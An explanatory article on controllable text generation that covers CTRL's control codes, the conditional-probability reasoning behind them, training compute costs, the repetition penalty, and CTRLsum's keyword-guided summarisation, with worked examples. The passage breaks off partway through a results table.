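# Controlling generated text with control codes and keywords, and what the training costs

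## How a language model can be told what to write

Controllable text generation is the branch of natural language processing that aims to produce text with a chosen property, such as a topic, a sentiment, a length or a set of words. Its main tool is the language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment comes next. The model learns to do this from a large body of text. Given only an opening, it continues in whatever way its training text makes likely, which may not be what the user wanted.

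Researchers call the property being controlled an attribute, and a user can specify one in several ways. One is to put a label, called a control code, in front of the text, as in CTRL, a 2019 model trained from scratch on labelled documents. Another is to list words that the output should centre on, as in CTRLsum, a 2020 summariser made by fine-tuning an existing model. A third is to write an instruction in ordinary language, as people do with chatbots. The same probability theory describes all of these methods, but their costs differ greatly and different people pay them.

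### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens. A token is a common word or a piece of a rarer one, taken from a fixed vocabulary; the model that Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, describe has a vocabulary of about 250,000. If a text is a sequence of tokens $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, the chain rule of probability gives

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

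where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before position $i$. The probability of "The film was released" is the probability of "The", times that of "film" after "The", times that of "was" after "The film", and so on. The rule holds for any sequence whatever and assumes nothing about language. Its value is practical, because it replaces the problem of assigning a probability to every possible text with one small problem repeated many times, next-token prediction.

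Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, trains the model to predict each token in a corpus from the tokens before it. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually appears there more probable. Training minimizes the loss, which is the sum of $-\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ over the corpus.

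Software usually generates text by drawing a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, appending it, and repeating. This means it sometimes picks unlikely tokens. Keskar and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A good model assigns most of the probability to Canberra but some to Sydney and Melbourne, so the software will occasionally pick one of the wrong cities.

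A conditional language model has one more item to the right of the bar, a condition $c$:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c).$$

The simplest method is to put a label in front of each training text as an extra token and leave the rest of the training procedure unchanged. Keskar and colleagues point out that the label influences even the first token of the generated text. An ordinary model has no context at that point, so it can only draw from the average of everything in its corpus.

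### An encyclopedia and a forum

Suppose a corpus consists of an encyclopedia and an internet forum in equal parts. Sentences go on differently in the two, so a good prediction depends on where the text comes from. If the training texts carry no labels, the model has to infer the source from the words so far. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write the prediction of such a model as a sum over the possible sources $f$:

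$$p(x_t \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{f} p(f \mid \text{context}) \times p(x_t \mid f, \text{context}).$$

The context is the text so far, and the factor $p(f \mid \text{context})$ is the guess about what kind of text this is.

If the opening "The film was" is one and a half times as common in the encyclopedia as in the forum, the guess is 0.6 for the encyclopedia and 0.4 for the forum. The sum below uses invented probabilities for two possible next tokens.

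| Next token | In the encyclopedia | In the forum | No label | Label "encyclopedia" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| released | 0.300 | 0.020 | 0.188 | 0.300 |
| awful | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.041 | 0.001 |

Without a label, the probability of "awful" is 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.100, so someone who wanted an encyclopedia article gets the word about one time in 25, compared with one time in a thousand with the label. Once "awful" appears in the text, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the source is the forum from 0.4 to about 0.985, and the model goes on to produce forum prose. When the user supplies $f$, the model doesn't have to guess the source, so a stray "awful" does not change it.

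A prompt, meaning text that the user gives to a finished model, can change the model's guess about $f$, but the model still has to guess. "The following is an encyclopedia article" is strong evidence about $f$ and might move the 0.6 close to 1, but later text can outweigh it. Castillo and colleagues stress that whoever writes the context controls the guess, so a few forum-like sentences could make the model write in forum style.

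Theory and some experiments support this picture. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) treats a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt as inference about a hidden concept, and shows that the ability appears when the pretraining data are a mixture of hidden Markov models, a simple kind of statistical text source. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated artificial text from 32 known grammars and trained small models on it, some with tokens that identified the grammar and some without. The models trained with these tokens had a much lower loss when the tokens were also present at test time, but predicted no better than the other models when the tokens were absent.

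When the opening was short, the model trained with labels did much worse without one. Given five tokens and no label, the model trained without labels completed 81% of strings grammatically, while the model trained with the fullest labels completed none, although half of its training strings had carried no label. Given 25 tokens, they completed 82% and 83%. Higuchi and colleagues explain that a model trained with labels learns poorly how to infer the missing information from the text, so it needs a longer opening when the label is absent. The grammars are very different from real prose and the models were small, but a builder who trains with labels should probably expect users to supply them.

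The formula also simplifies what happens in practice. A label specifies only what it names. If it names a forum that contains both jokes and legal advice, the model must still infer which of these it is continuing. And when the control code is a token, it is only one of many in the input. Training encourages the network to rely on it but doesn't guarantee that the network will.

### Labels before CTRL

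Conditional models of this kind are older than CTRL. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, trained one on 2.77 million sentences from film reviews, each labeled for six attributes: theme, sentiment, length, and whether the sentence was descriptive, personal or in the style of a professional critic. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step. Perplexity was 24.4 for a model without labels and 23.3 for the model given correct labels. Swapping the personal label for its opposite raised it to 27.5.

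The average gain from a correct label is small, presumably because most tokens in a review are the same whatever the label. The effect on generated sentences was much larger. When the requested attribute was a personal voice, control effectiveness, the share of outputs that show the requested attribute under a stated test, was 100%. That test was easy, since a sentence counted as personal if it contained "I" or "my", the same rule that had produced the training labels. For sentiment, human judges saw one sentence generated as positive and one as negative, and in 86.3% of pairs they correctly picked the reviewer who liked the film more.

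Ficler and Goldberg also tried training a separate model for each kind of text. Separate models did better than the single labelled model when a request involved only one or two attributes, but each further attribute reduced the amount of matching training data, and the single model overtook them. The single model could also handle combinations of labels absent from its training data. After Ficler and Goldberg removed every personal sentence about plot from the training data, 82.4% of the sentences the model generated for that combination were still about plot, and all were personal.

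Fan, Grangier and Auli (2017) applied the idea to news summaries in *Controllable Abstractive Summarization*. They put a marker before each article to specify the summary's length, a person or place to mention, or the news outlet whose style to follow. When they requested a name from the article's first three sentences, it appeared in 61% of summaries, compared with 15% for a baseline without control. For names from anywhere in the article, the figures were 34% and 8%, so the marker helped but did not guarantee that the summary would mention a minor character.

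Both systems were trained from scratch, each in a single run for a single task, so the labels could only go in that run.

### Four places where control can enter

Models now come out of several stages, and Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, sort control methods by when they intervene. Pretraining and fine-tuning belong to the training stage. Decoding, the step that turns predicted probabilities into actual tokens, and the prompt belong to the inference stage, when the finished model generates text. Each place makes its own demands:

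- For control learned in pretraining, the builder needs labels across a very large corpus and the budget for a full training run, while the user only has to supply a label.
- For control learned in fine-tuning, the builder needs a finished model and a much smaller set of suitable examples, and the user supplies the kind of label, keyword list or instruction that those examples contained.
- For control at decoding time, the builder leaves the model's parameters alone but needs some means of scoring or shifting the candidate tokens, and the user needs access to the model's probabilities and usually some patience.
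- For control through the prompt, the builder needs only a model that responds well to prompts, and the user has to find wording that works.

Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal states, also acts during generation and likewise needs access to those states. Prompting requires no training by the user, but a model that follows instructions reliably has usually been fine-tuned by someone else to do so.

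Surveys classify these methods differently. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models*, count prompts as fine-tuning, since many of the methods they cover train a short prefix while the model stays fixed. Liang and colleagues object to this, but their own "retraining" category covers both training from scratch and changing the architecture of an existing model. It therefore includes both CTRL and CoCon, even though they credit CoCon with avoiding training from scratch. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses "retraining" for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which it describes as costly to repeat for each new attribute. A reader who relies on the word "retraining" alone can easily misjudge how much training a method needs by a factor of a hundred.

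### Labels, training compute and work per text

Three costs hide behind the statement that a method is expensive, and a method can be cheap in one and ruinous in another.

Training first requires labelled text, and Ficler and Goldberg called obtaining the labels their main challenge. They took some from the review website, such as star ratings and whether the reviewer was a professional. They used rules for the rest, counting a sentence as descriptive if at least 35% of its words were adjectives and choosing its theme from hand-made word lists. Such labels take little work to produce but are noisy. The sentiment label described a whole review but was applied to every sentence in it, so praise in a negative review was labelled negative. Fan and colleagues could compute their labels from the reference summaries, which already had a length, a source and names. An attribute that can't be computed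 from the data this way needs a trained classifier or human annotators, whichever stage the labels are for.

Pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that pretraining the shared base of the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a family of open models, took 1,120,912 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). Turning that base into an instruction-following model took 7,128, less than a hundredth as much. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 GPU-hours for pretraining its model and about 4,000 for everything from fine-tuning onwards. Pretraining also uses far more data. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the developers of SmolLM3 used 8 trillion tokens in the first stage of pretraining alone and 37.5 billion unique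 tokens after pretraining.

These ratios somewhat understate the compute used for fine-tuning relative to pretraining. The reasoning version of the same Olmo model needed 96,561 GPU-hours after the base, mostly for reinforcement learning, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the pretraining stages took about 47 of the reasoning model's 56 days of training. The ratios also leave out failed runs and experiments. Morrison and colleagues estimate that each GPU-hour of final pretraining came with about two more of experiments, and each hour of the later stages with ten or more. Including these narrows the gap several-fold, but pretraining still takes much more compute. The full cost of pretraining should be attributed to control only when control is the reason for the run, because a developer who would pretrain a model anyway pays extra only for the labels.

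Decoding-time methods require extra computation for every text. Zhang and colleagues describe them as efficient to train but inefficient to run. Mix and Match, which repeatedly proposes and rejects changes to a draft, takes almost 11 seconds to produce a sequence of length 20. When Zhang and colleagues tried another method, it took around ten minutes to write one short rhyming poem. Whether this matters depends on how many texts are needed. If a decoding method adds ten GPU-seconds to each text, it takes about 2.6 million texts to use as much computation as the 7,128 GPU-hours that went into the instruction-following Olmo. A busy public service might generate that many in a day, while a researcher may want only a few thousand.

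## CTRL: training a model from scratch on labelled text

In September 2019 five researchers at the software company Salesforce released CTRL, then the largest language model that anyone could download. The announcement, Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, reports more than 50 control codes. CTRL learned them during pretraining, which took about two weeks on 256 processor cores. Some later researchers cite that run as the computation needed to control text with labels, though training any model of CTRL's size would have required most of it.

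### Labels that came with the text

Keskar and colleagues gathered text that came with some structure, such as the star rating on a review or the address of a web page, and turned that structure into codes without hiring anyone to label the text.

| Source | Domain code | What can follow the code |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Wikipedia | nothing |
| Project Gutenberg (old books) | Books | nothing |
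| CNN, the New York Times and other news | News | nothing |
| Amazon product reviews | Reviews | "Rating:" and a value from 1.0 to 5.0 |
| OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages | Links | all or part of a web address |
| Reddit forums | one for each forum, such as Legal or Horror | "Title:" or "Text:" |
| Translated sentences | Translation | a sentence and the names of two languages |
| Sets of questions and answers | Questions | "Q:" and a question |

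Each code stands for a particular source, including its usual topics and style, so the code's name can mislead. "Diet" stands for r/keto, a forum about one low-carbohydrate diet, so a user who wants general advice on eating will probably get a lot about carbohydrates. "Horror" stands for r/nosleep, where people post scary stories.

The researchers collected 180 GB of text. They threw out sequences with more than two tokens outside the model's vocabulary and stored the rest in a compressed format, which left 140 GB. They joined the documents into one long stream and inserted ratings, titles and web addresses, usually at the start of the document they belonged to. Finally, they cut the stream into sequences of 256 tokens, or 512 for a second version of the model, and put the domain code at the front of every sequence.

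The last step puts the domain code at the start of every sequence, but an address or rating appears only in a document's first sequence. If a web page fills ten sequences, for example, all ten begin with "Links", but only the first contains the page's address. The address would therefore probably have less influence on the later parts of a long text, though Keskar and colleagues did not measure this.

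Training minimizes the ordinary loss with the code added as a condition:

$$\mathcal{L}(D) = -\sum_{k=1}^{|D|} \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(x_i^k \mid x_{<i}^k, c^k).$$

Here $D$ is the set of training sequences, $x_i^k$ is token $i$ of sequence $k$, $c^k$ is that sequence's code and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters.

CTRL has no mode for writing without a control code. In the software's notes, Keskar and colleagues tell users who get nonsense to check that their text starts with a valid code, and they suggest "Links" for anyone with no preference. A model can avoid this restriction if its training includes some unlabelled text. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) had described such a model, Grover, a few months earlier in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. Grover has 1.5 billion parameters and writes news articles to fit a given website, date, author and headline. During training,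 Zellers and colleagues removed each of these fields 10% of the time, and removed everything except the article's body 35% of the time, so Grover can also write with some or all of the fields missing.

### One opening under several codes

Keskar and colleagues demonstrate the codes by giving the model the same opening under different codes. "A knife" becomes a satisfied customer's review under "Reviews", with a rating of 4.0 and a mention of a husband who cuts up his own meat. Under "Horror", it becomes a passage with a scream and a weeping spider that digs into a woman's foot. "My neighbor is" becomes a complaint about a jerk under "Relationships" and a threat to sue over the use of a pool under "Legal". An opening of two or three words is far too short to show what kind of text it comes from, so the code largely determines what follows.

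A second code narrows the result. "Reviews" followed by "Rating: 5.0" produces praise for a hair product, and "Rating: 1.0" produces a complaint about a flimsy phone case. Both samples then continue into another review with the same rating, presumably because reviews are short and a training sequence contained several in a row.

Web addresses give the finest control, since a user can make up new ones. The researchers invented a CNN address that contained a date and the words "us-president-meets-british-pm", and changed only the year:

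| Year in the address | Who meets in the generated article |
|---|---|
| 2007 | George W. Bush and Tony Blair |
| 2014 | Barack Obama and David Cameron |
| 2018 | Donald Trump and Theresa May |

No page with any of these addresses existed. In CTRL's training data, the text after the many real addresses containing "2014" mentioned Obama more often than Bush or Trump, so the year raised the probability of his name. Other parts of an address work in the same way. Given an invented CNN address with the words "star spotted", CTRL writes astronomy news, but with the same words in an entertainment site's address, it writes about a sighting of the actress Winona Ryder in New York. Developers of some recent models have gone back to using web addresses as labels.

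Given the year, the model names the right president each time, but the articles still contain factual errors. The 2007 address is dated 20 September, when Gordon Brown had been prime minister for almost three months. The 2018 article says Trump and May are meeting for the first time, but they had first met in January 2017. The training only teaches the model which names and phrases are likely to follow an address.

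Codes can also be combined in ways that the training data did not contain. When Keskar and colleagues started with "Diet" and continued in the format of the translation data, CTRL wrote alternating English and German sentences about losing ten kilograms. These sentences follow on from each other, unlike those produced with the Translation code. The researchers attribute this to the Diet code affecting the format of the text as well as its subject, since the diet forum posts ran over several lines while the translation data consisted of single lines in shuffled order.

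All of this evidence consists of samples. Keskar and colleagues don't report how often a code produces the kind of text it names, and they don't compare CTRL with a model trained on unlabelled text and given a well-chosen prompt. Ficler and Goldberg had published such counts for their film reviews two years earlier, and other researchers later measured CTRL's control.

Zellers and colleagues tested a similar model, Grover. Supplying the website, date, author and headline lowered its perplexity on the body of an article by 0.6 to 0.9 points, depending on the model's size, and the largest version reached a perplexity of 8.7. People also rated from 1 to 3 how well propaganda articles fitted their headlines. Grover's articles scored 2.64, and articles written by people scored 2.85. Labels can evidently have a large effect in a model of this size, but these results don't carry over to CTRL's codes,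 because a headline specifies far more than "Horror" does.

### The repetition penalty

A code only changes the model's probabilities, and the software still has to pick a token. Random sampling sometimes picks a wrong one, as in the example of Australia's capital. The software can avoid this by always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding), but even large models then start repeating the same phrases. As a compromise, Keskar and colleagues proposed choosing almost greedily while lowering the score of every token the model has already generated.

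The model gives each token $i$ in the vocabulary a score $s_i$. The software converts the scores to probabilities with

$$p_i = \frac{\exp\left(s_i / (T \cdot I_i)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(s_j / (T \cdot I_j)\right)},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice greedier as it approaches zero. $I_i$ equals a penalty $\theta$ if token $i$ has already appeared in the generated text, and 1 if it has not. (This $\theta$ has nothing to do with the model's parameters.) The researchers found that a penalty of about 1.2 worked well.

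Suppose the best candidate has a score of 11 and has appeared before, while the runner-up has a score of 10 and is new. Dividing 11 by 1.2 gives about 9.2, so the new token is chosen. If the repeated token had scored 15, it would still have 12.5 after the penalty and would appear again. A text can therefore keep using "the". The researchers say that the method needs a model with reliable predictions, because when the right word has already appeared, its score must be far enough ahead to stay highest after the penalty.

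The formula as printed fails for negative scores. Dividing a negative score by 1.2 brings it closer to zero, which makes the repeated token more likely. Software that uses the penalty has to treat negative scores separately, for instance by multiplying them by 1.2.

Nothing in this method depends on control codes. It works on the output of any finished model and takes no part in training.

### Working back from a text to its source

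Since each training sequence carries one domain code, CTRL can also run the inference in the other direction and rank the codes for a given text. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c).$$

To get $p(x \mid c)$, the software puts each code in front of the text in turn and multiplies the probabilities the model gives the text's tokens. The prior $p(c)$ is how likely each code is before anyone looks at the text.

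Keskar and colleagues gave every code the same prior, because they found that using each domain's share of the training data favoured the large domains too heavily. An example from their software notes shows how much difference the prior can make. For "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent", the perplexity is 21.2 with the code for the legal advice forum and 24.6 with the code for the personal finance forum. Perplexity is $p(x \mid c)^{-1/n}$ for a text $x$ of $n$ tokens and a code $c$. If each of the eight words is one token, the sentence is $(24.6/21.2)^8$, or about 3.3, times as probable under the legal code. Equal priors therefore rank the legal forum first, which is correct. If the finance forum had supplied five times as much text as the legal forum, priors based on each domain's share would rank finance first.

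The prior matters this much because the text is short. Over 80 tokens, the same difference in perplexity would put the legal code ahead by about 150,000 to 1, and no realistic prior would change the ranking. With a uniform prior, the ranking shows which label makes the text most probable. Working out where the text probably came from would require the real proportions of the labels.

Small changes to a short text can reorder the list. For "Global warming is a lie" without a full stop, the top three forums are r/eli5 (where people ask for simple explanations), r/science and r/unpopularopinion. With a full stop, they are r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science. Salesforce explains that the version with the full stop is a complete statement, while the other may be the start of a longer sentence. The full stop is an extra token, so it adds a factor to $p(x \mid c)$. If its probability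 were 0.5 under r/unpopularopinion and 0.1 under r/eli5 (invented figures), adding it would multiply the odds of r/unpopularopinion over r/eli5 by five.

The method compares labels and doesn't trace any sentence to a training document, so Salesforce overstates what it can do when it also describes the method as identifying the data that most influenced the model. Keskar and colleagues are more careful in the paper. They warn that a high rank doesn't indicate that a statement is true, and that contradictory statements often get the same sources.

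### The training bill

Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL for about two weeks on 256 cores of TPU v3, a Google chip for training neural networks, which comes to about 86,000 core-hours. They trained it for 800,000 steps with a batch size of 1,024. If the batch size counts sequences, the model processed about 210 billion tokens at 256 tokens per sequence, or 420 billion at 512.

A standard rule converts this into arithmetic operations:

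$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens processed. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which accounts for two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find how the loss depends on each layer's inputs and on each parameter. Each of these calculations takes about as much work as the prediction did, which adds four more.

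| | Sequences of 256 tokens | Sequences of 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 210 billion | 420 billion |
| Operations, with 1.63 billion parameters | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

The rule leaves out the computation for comparing tokens in the attention layers, but at these lengths that adds less than 4%. The larger uncertainty is which version of CTRL the published figures describe. Keskar and colleagues give one number of steps for two versions, but mention elsewhere that they trained the 256-token version for longer. Grover's training suggests that the higher figure is at least possible. Zellers and colleagues trained Grover on the same number of cores, also for two weeks, and their 800,000 steps with batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens also add up to 420 billion tokens. They paid $0.30 per core-hour and put the total at $25,000. At that price, CTRL's run would have cost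 about $26,000.

Hardware has improved a lot since then. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, reports that pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on 32 billion tokens takes 233 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GH200 chips. By the same rule, this is 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, about a tenth of CTRL's lower estimate. At that speed, CTRL's run would take about 2,500 GPU-hours by the lower estimate and 5,000 by the higher. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a current model of similar size, whose developers used about 22,500 GPU-hours on RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards and spent less than $5,090.

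Better training methods have cut the cost further. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), can now match the benchmark score of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by training for about three hours on eight H100 chips, which costs about $73. Repeating GPT-2's original training run on the same chips would cost much more, because it needs far more operations to reach the same score.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is at least 120,000 times as many as CTRL used. A laboratory or university department could repeat CTRL's run today without much trouble, but very few organisations could pretrain a frontier model to add control codes to it.

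### Did the labels make CTRL expensive?

Zandie and Mahoor (2021) make the usual complaint about this approach in *Topical Language Generation using Transformers*. They write that creating a labelled dataset and training on it from scratch takes a lot of effort, and that the resulting large model is restricted to the codes in its dataset. Their own method leaves the language model unchanged, so they had a reason to stress the difference. The three problems they raise (labelling, training from scratch and a fixed set of codes) apply to CTRL to very different degrees.

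The labels took almost no effort to collect. Amazon reviews come with ratings, and a program that fetches a web page must already have its address. But Zellers and colleagues had to spend $10,000 in computing credits to build their own collection of news articles. The money paid for finding and extracting the articles as well as their headlines and dates, and a news model trained without labels would have needed most of the same work.

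The labels also used very little computation. One token in every 256 was a domain code. If each code took the place of a token of text, the codes account for 0.4% of the run, or 336 of the 86,000 core-hours, which is about 80 minutes on all 256 cores. Ratings and web addresses took up some more tokens, but only near the start of documents. The codes barely enlarged the model either. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector of 1,280 numbers, so 50 codes make up 64,000 of the 1.63 billion parameters. The vectors for the whole vocabulary, which Keskar and colleagues set at 246,534 tokens, make up nearly a fifth of the model.

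The money went on pretraining from scratch, which a model without codes needs too. GPT-2 had no codes and was about as large as CTRL, and Karpathy puts its training at 32 TPU v3 chips for a week, or roughly $43,000 at the prices of the time. He assumes a higher hourly price than Zellers and colleagues paid, so his figure doesn't show that GPT-2 cost more than CTRL. CTRL's size made its text more fluent. Keskar and colleagues also released a version with 36 layers instead of 48, and they describe its text as markedly worse. A small model can still learn codes, as Ficler and Goldberg's film-review model had done.

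Keskar and colleagues did not train a version of CTRL on the same text without the codes, so no experiment isolates the codes' effect. A large hidden drawback seems unlikely, though. Correct labels make text easier to predict, as Grover's perplexity shows, so they are unlikely to have slowed training. The clearest drawback is that CTRL needs a code every time it generates text.

### Codes chosen before training

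Zandie and Mahoor's objection that the model is restricted to its codes is stronger. The developers of a model like CTRL have to choose the codes before training starts, and can only use distinctions already recorded in the data. CTRL has codes for dozens of forums, but none for formality, reading age or length. It has ratings for product reviews but nothing equivalent for news. Web addresses loosen the restriction because a user can put any words into one, but an invented address is effectively a prompt in an unusual format, and the model may not follow it. CTRL learned a single code for all of English Wikipedia, and Keskar and colleagues suggest that a future model could use finer codes, such as the address of each article.

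This approach also doesn't work with an existing model as it is. In 2019 someone with a copy of GPT-2 could not put "Reviews" in front of a prompt and expect the effect it has in CTRL, because GPT-2 had never been trained to treat that word as a label. Adding the codes would have required a whole pretraining run, whereas Salesforce was pretraining a model anyway and could include them with almost no extra compute.

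Fine-tuning can avoid both problems. Keskar and colleagues published code for fine-tuning CTRL within weeks of its release. The next year, *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation* (Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych, 2020) described a version of CTRL fine-tuned on new codes to write one-sentence arguments. Each code consisted of a topic, a side and an aspect to argue about. For example, "Nuclear energy CON cancer" prompts an argument that nuclear energy is bad because it causes cancer.

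For each of eight controversial topics, Schiller and colleagues retrieved up to 1.5 million documents from a web crawl and up to 1.5 million from Reddit comments. One classifier identified the sentences that were arguments, another labelled each as for or against, and a third model marked the aspects of the topic they addressed. The researchers then put all the arguments with the same topic, side and aspect into one document and placed a code giving all three in front of every sequence cut from it. Fine-tuning on 1.6 million sentences took about five days on a single V100 graphics processor, or about 120 GPU-hours, against 86,000 core-hours for CTRL's pretraining. The chips are different, but the gap is a factor of several hundred on any reasonable conversion.

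Schiller and colleagues had cheap computation but expensive labels, the reverse of Salesforce's situation. No website records which aspect of nuclear energy a sentence is about, so they had to train a model to detect it. To get training examples, they paid crowdworkers to mark the aspects in 5,032 arguments, with eight people working on each one.

The test of control was whether the requested aspect, or a synonym, appeared in the generated argument. It did in 79% of cases for the model trained on Reddit comments and 74% for the one trained on web pages, compared with 8% for a model fine-tuned on arguments that had not been sorted by aspect. The comparison slightly favours the method, because the third model was given aspects in a position where they had never appeared in its training. Still, 74% to 79% is a strong result for codes that were new to CTRL at fine-tuning.

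A text can contain the requested word and still make the wrong argument. Schiller and colleagues checked which side each output argued for, using the same classifier that had produced their training labels. Its labels mostly matched the codes, but it classified about 15% of the outputs as not being arguments. They also print sixteen arguments, the ones that an automatic quality model rated highest for each topic and each of the two data sources. Four of these argue for the wrong side. A request for an argument in favour of gun control, on the aspect "prevent", produced the claim that guns help to prevent tyranny. Another request, for an argument against school uniforms, produced a sentence about the lack of a "uniform system" for collecting data on students. Because the sixteen were chosen by score, they don't give an error rate.

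Schiller and colleagues chose CTRL because it had already been pretrained with control codes, which spared them the pretraining. They did not fine-tune a model of the same size, pretrained on unlabelled text, on the same arguments. Their experiment therefore shows that a pretrained model can learn new codes in five days on one processor, but not whether it helped that CTRL's two weeks of pretraining had included other codes.

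## CTRLsum: keyword control by fine-tuning an existing model

CTRLsum, a summariser that Salesforce released about a year after CTRL, needs no special pretraining. He, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) built it by fine-tuning BART-large, a 406-million-parameter model that Facebook had already pretrained and published. CTRLsum takes a document and a list of words, and writes a summary centred on those words. For example, a basketball fan can enter one player's name and get a summary about that player.

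BART's pretraining taught it to restore damaged text and involved no keywords, so all of CTRLsum's control comes from fine-tuning on ordinary pairs of documents and summaries. A summariser without control learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a summary $y$ given a document $x$. CTRLsum also conditions on keywords $z$, so it learns $p(y \mid x, z)$.

In training, the keywords come from the reference summary, which a person wrote for the document, so the model learns that the keywords it receives tend to appear in the summary. After training, users supply their own keywords. Unlike CTRL's fixed codes, these can be any words, because the model has learned to write about whatever words it receives.

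### How ROUGE compares two summaries

Software has to find the keywords in each training pair, and for this it needs a measure of how closely two texts match. He and colleagues use ROUGE, the standard measure in research on summaries, both to prepare the training data and to score the results. ROUGE counts the word sequences that a text shares with a reference summary. In its usual form, the score for sequences of $n$ words is

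$$\text{ROUGE-}n = \frac{2m}{a + b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of such sequences in the text and in the reference, and $m$ is the number they share. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Researchers usually multiply the scores by 100.

ROUGE counts only identical words. If the reference summary is "Marsby will close its old swimming pool in June", the sentence "The council is shutting the baths this summer" scores zero.

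### One article, step by step

Suppose a local newspaper prints this invented article:

1. The town council of Marsby voted on Tuesday to close the old swimming pool in June.
2. The pool opened in 1962 and has lost money for ten years.
3. About forty residents protested outside the town hall before the vote.
4. The mayor, Anna Holt, said that pool repairs cost millions.

Its editors add a summary: "Marsby will close its old swimming pool in June. Pool repairs cost millions, mayor says."

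The software first selects the source sentences that best match the summary, adding one at a time for as long as the ROUGE score rises. Using ROUGE-1 alone, it picks sentence 1 first. That sentence has 16 words, the summary has 15 and they share 7, so the score is 14/31, or 0.45. Adding sentence 4 raises the score to 24/41, or 0.59. Adding either of the other sentences would lower it to about 0.46, so the software stops. This excludes chance matches, such as "pool" in sentence 2.

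Next, the software takes the longest word sequences that the chosen sentences share with the summary. It then removes repeated words and stop words (very common words such as "in" and "the").

| | From sentence 1 | From sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences shared with the summary | "Marsby", "close", "old swimming pool in June" | "mayor", "pool repairs cost millions" |
| Without stop words and repeats | Marsby, close, old, swimming, pool, June | mayor, repairs, cost, millions |
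| After random dropout | Marsby, close, old, pool, June | mayor, repairs |

The words in the last row go in front of the article in their original order. A vertical bar separates the two groups, and a special marker separates the keywords from the article. The model is then trained to produce the editors' full summary.

The last row shows keyword dropout, the random removal of some keywords during training. The ten keywords in the row above cover 11 of the summary's 15 words, so a model that always received them could write nearly the whole summary by joining them with a few small words. He and colleagues found that without dropout, the model relies so heavily on the keywords that it rarely uses new words. When "swimming", "cost" and "millions" are missing from the list, the model has to find them in the article. Dropout probably also prepares the model for users who enter only one or two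 words, though the researchers give no figures for a model trained without it.

Ten keywords is a lot for such a short article. Most keyword extractors return only the few most important words, but He and colleagues kept nearly every content word that the summary shares with the chosen sentences. They wanted the link between keywords and summary to be so reliable that the model would not ignore a user's keywords later.

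### From keywords to a summary

A new article comes without a reference summary, so He and colleagues trained a second model to propose keywords. They fine-tuned BERT-large, another published model, to estimate the probability that each word in a document is a keyword, using the keywords from the training pairs as the correct answers. For a news article, the software picks the ten sentences with the highest average probability, then keeps up to 30 words from them with a probability above 0.25. The exact settings matter little, since ROUGE-2 on held-out news articles stayed between 22.4 and 23.0 across the values the researchers tried.

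Users can accept the tagger's keywords, add to them or replace them. One published example uses a news article about the US no-fly list. Given the keyword "Virginia", CTRLsum writes that a civil liberties group is challenging the government's new policy in federal courts in Oregon and Virginia. Given "FBI", it writes that an FBI centre manages the list and that people on it can't board commercial flights.

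The number of keywords controls the summary's length. He and colleagues sorted the training summaries by length into five groups of equal size and calculated the average number of keywords in each group. When a user chooses one of the five lengths, the software supplies the average number of keywords for that group, starting with those the tagger rates most probable. The model writes a longer summary because it has more keywords to cover, not because it is given a target length.

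When a request is hard to express as keywords, the user can give CTRLsum a prompt, which is always the beginning of a text for the model to continue. To get a list of a scientific paper's contributions, the user enters "the main contributions of this paper are: (1)". The software puts these words at the start of the output and also enters them as keywords. Users can ask questions in the same way. Given "Q: Where did the additional troops come from? A:", CTRLsum answers with the name of a military camp in the article.

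### Requests for a name

To test control over names, He and colleagues took 100 news articles, requested every person, place or organisation named in each article, one at a time, and counted how often the summary mentioned it. They also trained two other kinds of network with the same keyword method.

| System | Names from the first three sentences | Names from the whole article |
|---|---|---|
| BART without any request | 61.4% | 29.0% |
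| Fan and colleagues' marker, convolutional network | 61.2% | 33.8% |
| Keywords, convolutional network | 50.1% | 23.3% |
| Keywords, transformer without pretraining | 92.6% | 88.3% |
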